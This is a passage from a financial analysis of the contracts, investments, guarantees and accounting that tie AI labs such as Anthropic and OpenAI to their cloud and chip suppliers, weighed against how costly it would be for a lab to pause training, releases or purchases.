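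Outsiders know these clauses mainly from the prospectus's summary. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 exhibits attached to the first filing. They include financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, a chip lease and two office leases, but no hosting agreement with any of the three cloud providers. If there is a clause excusing Anthropic from payment when a government orders labs to stop, it is most likely in those hosting agreements. Such a clause would matter a lot to anyone comparing a voluntary pause with a compulsory one.

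Anthropic's most flexible large contracts are with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI subsidiary, which Zinner does not include among the suppliers financing the lab. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore leave both agreements by the end of May 2027 and save about $37 billion a year, slightly more than the average annual minimum it owes the three clouds together. So Anthropic could pause or even cut its purchases despite the cloud minimums, but it would lose capacity it uses now. Doing the same with the companies that own part of Anthropic would be harder. Their shares may have little to do with that, since the cloud contracts also run for much longer, and a supplier that builds for a decade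 of demand would want a firm commitment from any customer.

### Google's revenue targets

The minimums are what Anthropic must pay. Google and Amazon have also promised it more money, on conditions.

Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026. According to Zinner, Anthropic can ask for up to $20 billion more until December 2030. Access to that money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months and partly on conditions in some of its computing agreements with third parties. Google can defer the money linked to revenue if Anthropic misses a target. Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets so far, but it blacked out the figures in the exhibits.

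Other accounts put Google's remaining commitment to Anthropic at $30 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, reported in June that Google had committed $10 billion at once and another $30 billion if Anthropic met milestones. Rijo also describes $30 billion of funding that Google can tie to revenue targets. The $20 billion figure is better supported for what remained by the autumn, because Cape Fear Advisors found that Alphabet's own reports list a $20.0 billion commitment to "a private company". Google may have paid $10 billion of the $30 billion in the meantime, but this is only a guess. Amazon's remaining commitment fell this way, from $20 billion to $15 billion, when it put $5 billion into Anthropic's next funding round.

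A training pause would not directly affect the revenue condition. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models and meeting its targets until customers began to leave for better models. A release pause would affect sales in much the same way, but Anthropic would also be paying to train models it couldn't sell. In either case, customers could leave quickly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts the lab's fixed bills with customers who can leave at any time.

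A drop in sales would take a while to show because the targets cover twelve months of sales and Anthropic grew so fast in 2026. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and $17.0 billion in the third quarter, about 47% more than in the second. That implies roughly $4.7 billion for the first quarter and $11.5 billion for the second. The table shows the twelve-month total if a pause began at the end of September 2026, in one case with sales holding at the third-quarter level and in the other with sales falling 15% every quarter.

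| Twelve months to | Sales stay level | Sales fall 15% a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | $50.2 billion | $47.7 billion |
| March 2027 | $62.4 billion | $55.2 billion |
| June 2027 | $67.8 billion | $54.0 billion |
| September 2027 | $67.8 billion | $45.9 billion |

Even if sales shrank by 15% a quarter, the twelve-month total would keep rising until March 2027, because strong quarters would still be replacing much weaker ones from a year earlier. A six-month pause might not cost Anthropic any of Google's money. A longer pause probably would if the targets rise over time, which is likely for targets that run to 2030. The twelve-month total would also offer less protection to a lab that had stopped growing before it paused.

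A pause in purchases would not affect revenue as long as the existing machines could meet demand. The risk comes from the other condition, which covers third-party computing agreements. If it requires Anthropic to keep those agreements in force, cancelling one could block Google's money even if sales were on target. If it only requires Anthropic to avoid defaulting, Anthropic could stop signing new contracts and still meet the condition.

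### Amazon's capacity milestones

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and bought $10 billion of shares in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones under the two companies' commercial agreements. These terms resemble Nvidia's offer to OpenAI and AMD's warrant more closely than Google's revenue test does, because Amazon invests more as Anthropic takes more of the computing capacity Amazon sells.

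The exhibits omit the capacity figures, so outsiders can't tell how much computing capacity triggers each $5 billion payment, or whether Anthropic has already ordered enough to reach the milestones. If it has, pausing new purchases would not stop the payments as long as Anthropic accepted the deliveries due under its existing contract. If the later milestones require new orders, Anthropic would forgo up to $15 billion that Amazon would otherwise have invested in exchange for shares or notes.

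As with AMD's warrant, a condition based only on capacity could still be met during a pause in training or releases, although a release pause might make the machines harder to pay for. Google's condition is therefore more sensitive to releases, while Amazon's is more sensitive to purchases. No published condition from either company requires Anthropic to train a stronger model.

The money at stake has also shrunk relative to Anthropic's funds. The lab raised about $91.6 billion from the public when it listed. It sold another $26.0 billion of shares in a private placement to seven suppliers: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026), Google's purchase included part of what it had already committed. Google's agreement let it put up to $10 billion of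 the remaining $20 billion towards the placement, so at least $10 billion should be left.

Google and Amazon would then still be holding back $25 billion to $35 billion, compared with the roughly $118 billion before fees that Anthropic had just received. Losing the conditional money would hurt Anthropic, but it probably wouldn't determine whether the company could afford to pause. The $276.2 billion of minimum payments matters far more. In 2023, when Anthropic was small, a withheld $5 billion might well have determined whether it could afford to pause.

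### Amazon's investment in OpenAI

Amazon has a similar arrangement with OpenAI. In February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion, with $15 billion upfront and $35 billion once OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI in turn added $100 billion over eight years to its $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), signed in November 2025, bringing the total to $138 billion. AIStockWire's tracker lists $248 billion of Amazon contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, and subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion gives the same total for OpenAI.

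The Information reported shortly before the deal that the later $35 billion could depend on OpenAI either listing on the stock market or achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that can do most work as well as people can. If so, the AGI condition is unusual in tying money to a lab making its models more capable, and a training pause would prevent OpenAI from meeting it. OpenAI could still qualify by listing its shares, but a company preparing to list has to tell investors how it expects to grow, and an open-ended training or release pause would make that harder. A purchase pause could also make it harder, although it would not breach either condition as reported.

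The first $15 billion creates a weaker incentive because OpenAI doesn't have to return it if it stops spending. OpenAI may still owe the $138 billion of spending it promised, but as with Azure, the public doesn't know how easily it can get out of that commitment.

### The Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic agreement

*Anthropic IPO Preview*, a timeline of the lab's funding, records that Microsoft agreed on November 18, 2025, to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. At the same time, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, twice the two companies' maximum combined investment and six times Microsoft's maximum. Part of the investment arrived in February 2026 in a larger funding round.

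Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to Microsoft has since reached $44.9 billion. The November 2025 announcement allowed for up to one gigawatt of additional capacity, and Anthropic may have ordered some of it. Payments under the contract began only in November 2026 and run until mid-2033.

Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft buys Nvidia's chips to provide it, so Nvidia's investment in Anthropic can come back through Microsoft. Because Anthropic's contract is with Microsoft, Microsoft would hold the right to payment in a purchase pause. Nvidia would already have been paid for the chips it had delivered and would lose only future orders. At least while computing is scarce, Microsoft might also be more willing than a chipmaker to let a customer hand back some machines, because it can rent many of them to someone else.

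Neither Microsoft nor Nvidia has published milestones for the rest of its investment. The table leaves out the November 2026 placement because Anthropic has not said how much each of the seven buyers bought.

| Investor and lab | Money in | Condition on later money | Spending promised in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | About $13 billion pledged since 2019 | Terms of the instalments not public | $250 billion on Azure, exit terms not public |
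| Amazon in OpenAI | $15 billion, then up to $35 billion | Reportedly a stock market listing or AGI | $138 billion on AWS, exit terms not public |
| Amazon in Anthropic | $18 billion by June 2026, then up to $15 billion | Capacity milestones, figures redacted | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 |
| Google in Anthropic | About $10 billion under the March 2026 agreement, then up to $20 billion, partly used in the placement | Twelve-month revenue, targets redacted, and terms in other computing agreements | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
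| Microsoft in Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | None published | At least $44.9 billion by mid-2033 |
| Nvidia in Anthropic | Up to $10 billion | None published | No minimum of its own, but chip sales to Microsoft |

If Amazon pays everything it has promised Anthropic, it will have invested $33 billion in return for at least $110 billion in cloud spending, or 30 cents for each dollar spent. For Microsoft and Anthropic, the figure is 11 cents. These ratios somewhat overstate the circular part of the deals, because Anthropic can spend the investors' cash on anything, including wages and other suppliers. They also understate the benefit to the labs, which get computing they would otherwise have had to rent from somebody else.

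### How far the investors can push

Anthropic's suppliers have little power to press its board to change course, though large shareholders usually can. They mostly hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary Class A shares but no vote except where the law requires one. These shares generally gain a vote only when the supplier sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic generally elects a majority of the board. If the board decided to pause, Google and Amazon could not vote the board out.

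Microsoft's 27% of OpenAI does not bring control either, because OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the board of the for-profit company.

Anthropic's agreements also limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%. Each investor can waive its own cap, which weakens the protection for Anthropic. Waiving a cap would let an investor hold more shares but would not give it more votes.

Amazon's cap is also a poor measure of how much Amazon stands to gain from Anthropic's growth. Amazon still has $6.2 billion of old interest-free notes that did not convert into shares, because converting them would have taken it over 12%. The notes have become very valuable because they would convert at old prices. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion on September 30, or about $70.91 for each share they represent, which implies roughly 1.84 billion shares. A similar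 calculation puts Amazon's existing shares at about 1.64 billion. Together, the notes and shares gave Amazon an economic interest of roughly a quarter of the company before the listing diluted it.

A supplier gains from a lab's wasted computing only if its profit margin is larger than its share of the lab. With a quarter of Anthropic, Amazon would need a margin above about 25%, not 12%, so it has more reason to care whether Anthropic spends its money well. It also has more to lose if a pause lowers Anthropic's share price, which works in the opposite direction.

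When the notes fall due, Amazon can choose to recover the $6.2 billion by withholding money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. Amazon could do this even if Anthropic were short of cash during a pause and wanted to delay repayment.

The cloud companies also sell Anthropic's models to their own customers. Sales through their marketplaces made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. No published term lets the cloud companies end those sales if Anthropic stops training models or buying cloud services, and they would lose the fees they earn on the sales if they did. Even so, a lab deciding whether to pause would have to consider that these companies can, without casting a vote, collect a minimum payment from it, withhold an investment and influence how many customers see its products.

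## Nvidia's lease guarantee and Broadcom's notes for Anthropic's chips

Amazon and Google invested their own money in Anthropic. A supplier can also help a lab without paying anything at first. In 2026 Nvidia promised to cover OpenAI's bills if OpenAI failed to pay them, and Broadcom agreed to let Anthropic pay later.

Nvidia offered the guarantee because its customers have trouble borrowing. In its quarterly report of August 2026, Nvidia (2026) explained that AI labs and smaller cloud companies want more computing than they can finance, because their credit is not investment grade, meaning good enough for cautious lenders. OpenAI's promise to pay rent for 20 years may not satisfy a data center developer's lenders. Nvidia's promise is more credible because the company made a net profit of $118 billion in the first half of its fiscal year.

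Nvidia's first guarantee of a partner's lease, disclosed in late 2025, was capped at $860 million, according to State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026). By the spring of 2026, its guarantees for smaller cloud companies totaled at most $3.5 billion, and Nvidia had received warrants in return. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a single customer.

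### OpenAI's lease in Ohio

Nvidia (2026) announced on August 17 that OpenAI would rent a data center campus in Pike County, Ohio, for 20 years. SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese technology group SoftBank, will build the campus around a former uranium enrichment plant. Nvidia is guaranteeing part of OpenAI's payments on the first 4.25 gigawatts, which SB Energy will build in nine phases, and has an option to support another 3.75 gigawatts. The first 800 megawatts should open in 2028.

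In exchange, the campus will use only Nvidia's systems, apart from "limited exceptions" that Nvidia has not described. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. OpenAI and SoftBank had invested $1 billion in the company some months earlier (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*), so OpenAI is a part-owner of its landlord.

The cap equals $24.7 billion per gigawatt. In total, it is less than half of the $250 billion in earlier press reports, which Fortune (2026) noted had worried Nvidia's shareholders. The guarantee covers defined parts of the lease and power payments, which pay for what the industry calls "land, power and shell". OpenAI still has to finance the chips, which would cost about $149 billion at New Street Research's estimate of $35 billion a gigawatt.

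### What must happen before Nvidia pays

Nvidia attached the standard form of its contract with SB Energy to the quarterly report, with many figures blacked out. The contract is a residual value guarantee, so the amount Nvidia owes depends on what the site is worth after OpenAI leaves. Nvidia pays for a loss of value only after the following steps.

1. SB Energy finishes a phase and the lease on it begins. SB Energy cannot claim for lost value until the building meets agreed "ready for service" conditions.
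2. OpenAI becomes insolvent, or misses payments and does not make them up in the time allowed. Nvidia may make the missing payments itself to keep the lease alive.
3. SB Energy has the right to end the lease and actually intends to use it. It notifies Nvidia, which then has a set period to check the claim.
4. Nvidia chooses what happens to the site. It can take over the lease or name another company to do so, have SB Energy look for a new tenant, have it sell the site, or let the lease end. It can also put off the choice for up to a year if it pays certain costs in the meantime.
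5. SB Energy recovers less from a new tenant or buyer than the guaranteed minimum value of the lease. Nvidia pays the difference.

Nvidia blacked out the exact formula, but Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026) quotes Nvidia's summary of the last step, in which the company pays "an amount generally equal to any shortfall". Suppose the guaranteed minimum for one phase is $12 billion, which is close to an even split of the cap across the nine phases.

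| What SB Energy recovers from a new tenant or buyer | What Nvidia pays |
|---|---|
| $12 billion or more | Nothing |
| $8 billion | $4 billion |
| $3 billion | $9 billion |

If Nvidia takes over the lease, it makes no such payment but becomes responsible for the rent.

OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for everything it pays under the guarantee. State of AI points out that this promise falls due only after OpenAI has failed to pay its rent, and so is probably worthless. That is right if OpenAI is bankrupt. But if OpenAI still had money and stopped paying because it no longer wanted the site, it would owe Nvidia $4 billion in the middle row of the table. The guarantee therefore protects SB Energy and its lenders, but does little to make stopping payment cheaper for OpenAI.

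Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays rent. The guarantee on each phase lasts at most 20 years, and ends earlier if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating or ends the lease under its terms. Nvidia did not publish the lease with the guarantee, so readers cannot tell from the guarantee alone when OpenAI may leave. It would be ordinary for the lease to let OpenAI leave if SB Energy delivers late, but a right to leave because OpenAI had decided to slow down would be much more valuable in a pause.

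Another clause bars changes to the lease without Nvidia's written consent. Guarantors often ask for this kind of veto, since a tenant and landlord could otherwise agree on terms that increased the guarantor's risk. Here it also gives Nvidia, which hopes to sell the chips, a say in how fast OpenAI builds. If OpenAI and SB Energy agreed to delay the last few phases by two years, they would still have to ask Nvidia. They might go ahead without its consent, but Nvidia would not be liable for the changed terms, and SB Energy's lenders would be unlikely to accept that.

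### Nvidia's answer to the charge of circularity

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, published a long post about the deal the day it was announced. State of AI quotes his answer to whether it was circular financing: "No. OpenAI will pay the lease."

If all goes well, none of Nvidia's guarantee money will reach SB Energy. But according to the contract, SB Energy agreed to the lease "if and only if" Nvidia provided the guarantee. In its quarterly report, Nvidia also describes the exclusive use of its systems as what it receives in exchange. The deal is therefore circular regardless of who pays the rent, because Nvidia's credit made the lease possible and the lease reserves the site for Nvidia's products.

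Even so, the label matters less than the effect on Nvidia's incentives. Rooprai and Bautzer report that Huang expects up to $600 billion of revenue from OpenAI by 2030 on 16 gigawatts, or $37.5 billion a gigawatt. At Nvidia's gross margin of 75%, that would be about $28 billion of gross profit a gigawatt. The most Nvidia could lose on the guarantee is $24.7 billion a gigawatt. It could therefore sell OpenAI one generation of chips, pay out the whole guarantee and still be about $3 billion a gigawatt ahead, before research costs and tax. This gives Nvidia a reason to fill the site even if it thinks OpenAI might fail.

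This overstates the gain if Nvidia could have sold the same chips to somebody else. Nvidia reported supply constraints in August 2026, and while those last, a guarantee does little to raise its total sales. It may do more to keep out competitors, by affecting which supplier OpenAI chooses more than how many chips it buys. OpenAI has also ordered chips from AMD and Cerebras, but those companies mostly can't supply the 4.25-gigawatt campus, which is reserved for Nvidia's systems.

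### If OpenAI stopped

If OpenAI stopped buying chips but kept paying rent, Nvidia would lose sales but owe nothing under the guarantee, and OpenAI would pay for the empty buildings. A pause in training would not trigger the guarantee either. A pause in releases would be more dangerous for Nvidia, because OpenAI might lose too much revenue to pay the rent.

As a guarantor, Nvidia cares about OpenAI's ability to pay, which more scaling doesn't always help. Nvidia would be released from its guarantee if OpenAI earned a satisfactory credit rating, and that might happen sooner if OpenAI borrowed less and built more slowly. As a chip seller, however, Nvidia wants OpenAI to build more. Judging by the margins, Nvidia's interest as a seller is probably larger, at least until OpenAI has bought its chips.

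Nvidia's losses in a default would depend on who else wants the site. Huang argues that other labs, cloud companies or businesses would take over the space because Nvidia's systems can do so many kinds of work. State of AI objects that OpenAI is most likely to default when demand for AI computing is weak, and that nobody has ever had to find a new tenant for a campus of this size.

Both could be right about different pauses. If OpenAI paused alone and then gave up the campus, its competitors would probably want it, and Nvidia might pay nothing. If all the large labs paused together, SB Energy might not find a tenant willing to pay near the old rent, and Nvidia would then owe close to the maximum. The exclusive-use rule, which applies to the site for 20 years, could make it harder to find a new tenant because it might exclude those that prefer other chips.

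None of this applies before 2028, when the first lease is due to begin. If OpenAI withdrew in 2027, SB Energy and its lenders would be the most exposed. The contract defines a payment for a lease that ends before the building is ready, but Nvidia blacked out the formula.

### Broadcom's notes in place of rent

Broadcom helps Google design its TPUs. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with both companies for several gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. Anthropic later disclosed a five-year lease worth $125.2 billion and an arrangement under which Broadcom could finance about a third of it, according to the Reuters article *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, published by KSL.

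The arrangement is unusual because Broadcom lends to Anthropic without handing over any money. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom rent every quarter for chips that Broadcom owns. Instead of paying cash, Anthropic can issue Broadcom notes, which are written promises to pay later, for up to $42 billion in total. According to Rijo, the agreement rules out any cash payment to Anthropic under the notes.

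The notes carry 9% interest a year, well below the 15% that Kahn reported for some startups. Anthropic doesn't pay the interest in cash. Broadcom adds it to the debt every quarter, and this compounding raises the effective annual rate to about 9.3%. Notes issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13% interest, or about 13.6% with compounding.

If the rent is spread evenly over the five years, one year costs about $25 billion. The table shows how the debt would grow if Anthropic deferred that amount all at once and repaid nothing.

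| Time since Anthropic deferred the rent | Owed at 9% | Owed at 13% |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $25.0 billion | $25.0 billion |
| One year | $27.3 billion | $28.4 billion |
| Three years | $32.7 billion | $36.7 billion |
| Five years | $39.0 billion | $47.4 billion |

A lab can easily carry this debt while its revenue is growing fast, but the burden gets heavier each year if revenue stops growing. Anthropic's revenue rose about 47% in one quarter of 2026, while the debt would take almost five years to grow by half. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter 2026 pace of $68 billion a year, one year's deferred rent would rise from 37% of annual revenue to 57% over five years.

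The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares. If Broadcom decides when to convert, as the holder usually does, it will do so when the shares are worth more than the debt. Anthropic would then repay Broadcom in stock and keep its cash. If a pause lowered the share price, Broadcom would prefer to be repaid in cash, just when Anthropic had less of it. Anthropic blacked out several of the conversion prices in its exhibits, so it is hard to estimate how far the shares would have to fall before Broadcom preferred cash.

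### Default on the chip lease

The higher rate presumably applies while Anthropic is breaking its obligations to Broadcom. If so, a training pause would not raise the rate as long as Anthropic took the chips and paid for them, but a purchase pause might if Anthropic refused machines it had already agreed to lease. An increase from 9% to 13% on the full $42 billion would be painful but bearable, adding about $1.8 billion in the first year.

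The lease itself is a bigger threat. Anthropic warned investors that certain payment or performance defaults could make a substantial part of its lease obligations due immediately, and could limit its use of the notes to cover them. If it defaulted after two years of equal payments, about $75 billion of rent would remain. If half of that came due immediately, Anthropic would owe $37.6 billion and might have to pay it in cash. Anthropic has also placed money in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

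The notes could help with a shorter pause, though. At the average rent, $42 billion would cover about 20 months. If Anthropic could choose when to issue the notes, and had not already defaulted, it could stop releasing models for a year, lose some revenue and still meet its rent without spending cash. Nvidia's guarantee would not help OpenAI pause in this way, because it takes effect only after OpenAI has failed.

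Broadcom has strong reasons to want Anthropic to keep growing. trend.at's *Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Chips* (2026) projects that Anthropic will provide around a third of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027, or about $38 billion of the $115 billion Broadcom forecasts. Analysts at the bank Mizuho had put Anthropic's share at $42 billion in the spring, according to James. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would lose rent and might never collect on the notes, while the chips it got back would lose value every year. The technology news site DIGIT reported in April that the deal was conditional on Anthropic's "continued commercial success". Like Google's revenue targets, this condition puts more pressure on a lab that stops releasing models than on one that stops training them.

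Broadcom can pass on some of this risk because it may name a financing partner. If an outside lender took the notes and paid Broadcom in cash, the lender would bear the loss in a default. With no chip sales to protect, it might be less patient than Broadcom with a lab that asked for more time. SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Broadcom itself also wanted to borrow up to $100 billion to support Anthropic and other companies.

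*Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, describes another reported deal, worth roughly $36 billion, in which a separate company would borrow to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would support the chips' resale value for the lenders who are repaid first. Augment had seen no confirmation that the deal had closed. If it went ahead on those terms, Broadcom would be giving a guarantee like Nvidia's, but on chips, which age much faster than a building with a power connection.

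### Nvidia as tenant of last resort

In September 2025, CoreWeave announced that Nvidia, which supplies its chips, had agreed to buy any data center capacity CoreWeave could not sell to other customers. The agreement runs until April 2032, and the order has an initial value of $6.3 billion.

In 2026 Nvidia turned this into a standard offer for selected cloud companies. The cloud company buys Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia commits to rent computing capacity from it, typically for six years. If another customer will pay more, the cloud company can sell the capacity to that customer instead, which reduces Nvidia's commitment. In some cases Nvidia also gets a share of the revenue. These commitments came to $36 billion in July 2026. Nvidia has separately signed about $20 billion of data center leases that it expects to hand over to other companies.

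Suppose a cloud company has capacity that would rent for $10 billion a year and sells $7 billion of it. Nvidia rents the other $3 billion. If a lab paying $2 billion a year leaves when its contract ends, Nvidia's bill rises to $5 billion and the cloud company's income stays about the same. If the lab's contract is still running, the lab has to pay before Nvidia does.

Having Nvidia as a backup buyer could make it cheaper for a lab to stop. The cloud company depends less on long contracts to satisfy its lenders, so it can offer shorter ones, and a lab on a short contract can pause by not renewing. Nvidia then bears the cost that a take-or-pay commitment would have placed on the lab.

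Nvidia would have only a modest reason to keep that lab renting. The commitments never exceed $8 billion in any fiscal year, or about 2% of Nvidia's annual sales at the latest quarterly pace. Nvidia also depends less on any one customer than it does in Ohio, since any paying tenant reduces what Nvidia owes. It can also use the machines to train its own open models. If one lab paused its purchases, Nvidia would have a strong reason to pass the computing on to labs that had not paused.

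## What company accounts and central banks show about the size of the loops

The size of a loop can be measured by how much of a lab's spending goes to companies that own part of it, or by how much of a supplier's sales and wealth depends on the lab. These measures can give very different results. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft is $44.9 billion, which is a huge sum for the lab but brings in only about 2% of Microsoft's yearly revenue.

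### What the labs pay their owners

The reporter Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors' summary, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion. About half of its costs, or $17 billion, went to Microsoft, which was roughly $4 billion more than OpenAI's entire revenue. Some of that may have been Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales rather than rent for computing. Unlike a minimum rent, that share would shrink if sales fell in a pause.

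Two of OpenAI's investors were also its customers. In 2025, Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million for its products and SoftBank paid $867 million, together about 9% of OpenAI's revenue.

Anthropic's spending commitments are larger than its current bills. In *Is there an AI bubble?*, an online map of the industry's circular deals, Francis counts $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases in Anthropic's amended prospectus, nearly all for computing. That is more than fifty times Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but the commitments are spread over many years. Anthropic's lease on a Kentucky campus, for instance, lasts 20 years.

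About half of the $895 billion falls due before the end of 2030, or about $105 billion a year. Anthropic's sales are running at $68 billion a year, so its revenue would have to average about 55% more than it does now to cover these payments, before any wages. That is plausible for a company that grew 47% in a single quarter, and it becomes a serious problem only if growth stops early.

The minimum payments that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to about 31% of Francis's $895 billion total for Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic owes another $125.2 billion under its chip lease with Broadcom, which bought Anthropic shares in November. If Francis's total includes that lease, as a count of leases should, about 45% of Anthropic's commitments are to companies that also own part of it. That is close to OpenAI's proportion in 2025, though Anthropic's share is divided among four part-owners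 instead of one.

### What the suppliers own and what they depend on

Nvidia held $99 billion of its customers' shares on July 26, 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier, according to Francis. That was slightly more than its $96.2 billion of revenue that quarter. The comparison is a bit unfair, since it sets the current value of all those shares against three months of sales.

Amazon has the largest documented gain. It had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by June 2026 and valued the stake at $238.7 billion in its latest quarterly report, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is about 13 times what Amazon paid and more than twice the $110.0 billion that Anthropic must spend on Amazon's cloud.

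Amazon therefore has more to lose from a pause as a shareholder than as a seller of computing. If a pause cut the value of Anthropic's shares by 30%, Amazon would lose roughly $72 billion on paper. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon, which average $11 billion a year, would continue.

Alphabet's stake in Anthropic is harder to measure because Alphabet reports large gains "largely from a private company" without naming the company. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that all of Alphabet's private holdings equal about 31% of its revenue, which implies that the Anthropic stake is worth at most about $125 billion.

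Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, gave a much smaller figure for the whole industry. He said that the large cloud companies and GPU makers hold more than $100 billion of cumulative equity investments in labs and cloud startups, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). Amazon's stake in Anthropic alone is worth more than twice that. Barr probably counted the money the suppliers had put in, while Amazon's figure includes gains. The amount put in is the better measure of how much funding a lab received, but market value better reflects what a supplier would lose.

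Backlog is the obvious place to look on the sales side, but suppliers rarely name the customers who owe it. Google's contract with Anthropic is part of a cloud backlog of hundreds of billions of dollars, with no customer named. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion in the newsletter's tracker of computing deals that AIStockWire used. A cloud company that has contracts with both labs has spread its risk less than it might seem, because both depend on the same market.

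Cape Fear Advisors measures suppliers' dependence on Anthropic more precisely. It divides each commitment by the length of the contract and compares the result with the supplier's yearly revenue.

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| Nscale, a young cloud company | About 2,300% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Akamai, a web-hosting and cloud company | 39% |
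| Alphabet | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

Losing Anthropic's business would barely reduce the revenue of the three big cloud companies, whereas Nscale is building its company around that business. But the suppliers that need Anthropic most don't necessarily have the most binding contracts with it. After the first few months, Anthropic can leave SpaceX's computing contracts on 90 days' notice, while it owes Amazon minimum payments until 2036.

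### How the accounts record the deals

Three accounting rules explain why neither end's headline figures can be taken at face value.

When a seller gives its customer shares or warrants, US accounting rules treat their value as a price cut, which reduces the seller's revenue. Suppose a chipmaker sells $20 billion of chips and includes a warrant worth $4 billion. It records revenue of $16 billion. But the chipmaker generally values the warrant on the day it grants it and does not update that value as its shares rise. If the shares triple before the customer earns them, the customer receives $12 billion and the chipmaker still deducts only $4 billion. The accounts would then show a discount of 20% when the customer was getting 60%. Someone relying on AMD's reported revenue could therefore badly underestimate how strongly its warrant rewards OpenAI for buying more chips.

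Gains on shares can raise a supplier's profit without bringing in any cash. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion, mostly because new investors had paid more for Anthropic's shares. A rise in the value of its shares can also make the lab record a loss. Anthropic's convertible notes count as debt, which grows as the shares Amazon could convert them into become more valuable. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic recorded a charge of $94.3 billion for this, nearly three times its revenue in that period. Similar revaluations probably explain most of the gap between OpenAI's operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 and its net loss of $60.4 billion.

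These entries would reverse in a pause. If Anthropic's share price fell by 20% and the value of the notes fell with it, Anthropic would report a paper gain of about $26 billion even though its prospects had worsened, and Amazon would report a loss on its holding.

The valuations are also rough. Cape Fear Advisors noticed that on September 30 Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Some gap is normal because the two companies measure from different positions, but this $15.7 billion gap is larger than the $15 billion Amazon has yet to invest.

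Guarantees mostly stay off the balance sheet until the guarantor expects to pay. Meta has guaranteed the future value of a data center campus in Louisiana but has recorded no liability, because it does not consider a payment probable. Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion borrowed by a company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors pieced that deal together from the filings of four companies, including a notice in which Broadcom described Anthropic only as "a customer".

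This rule makes the accounts a poor early warning. Although a supplier has an interest in a lab's growth throughout, its recorded liability can be close to zero while the lab is growing and jump by billions once the lab looks likely to miss its rent.

### Four ties out of eighteen

Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's November 10 prospectus with everything its suppliers, investors and hosts had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2026. It found 18 ties, counting Google's shares and Google's cloud contract as two.

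| Who names the tie | Number of ties | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 4 | Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale, SpaceX |
| Only Anthropic | 8 | Nvidia |
| Only the other company | 4 | Akamai |
| Neither | 2 | CoreWeave |

Even four is a generous count. Broadcom and SpaceX named Anthropic in documents they had to file after a particular event, then called it "our customer" and "Customer B" in their quarterly reports. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai but does not mention Akamai in its prospectus. CoreWeave issued a press release about a deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but neither company's filings name the other.

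Most of this is probably not concealment, since a company has to disclose what matters to its own shareholders, and a contract that is enormous for Anthropic can be too small for Alphabet to single out. A reader with Anthropic's prospectus can work out which "private company" Alphabet means. Regulators sometimes push for more disclosure. In May 2026, SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its computing agreement with Anthropic as a material contract.

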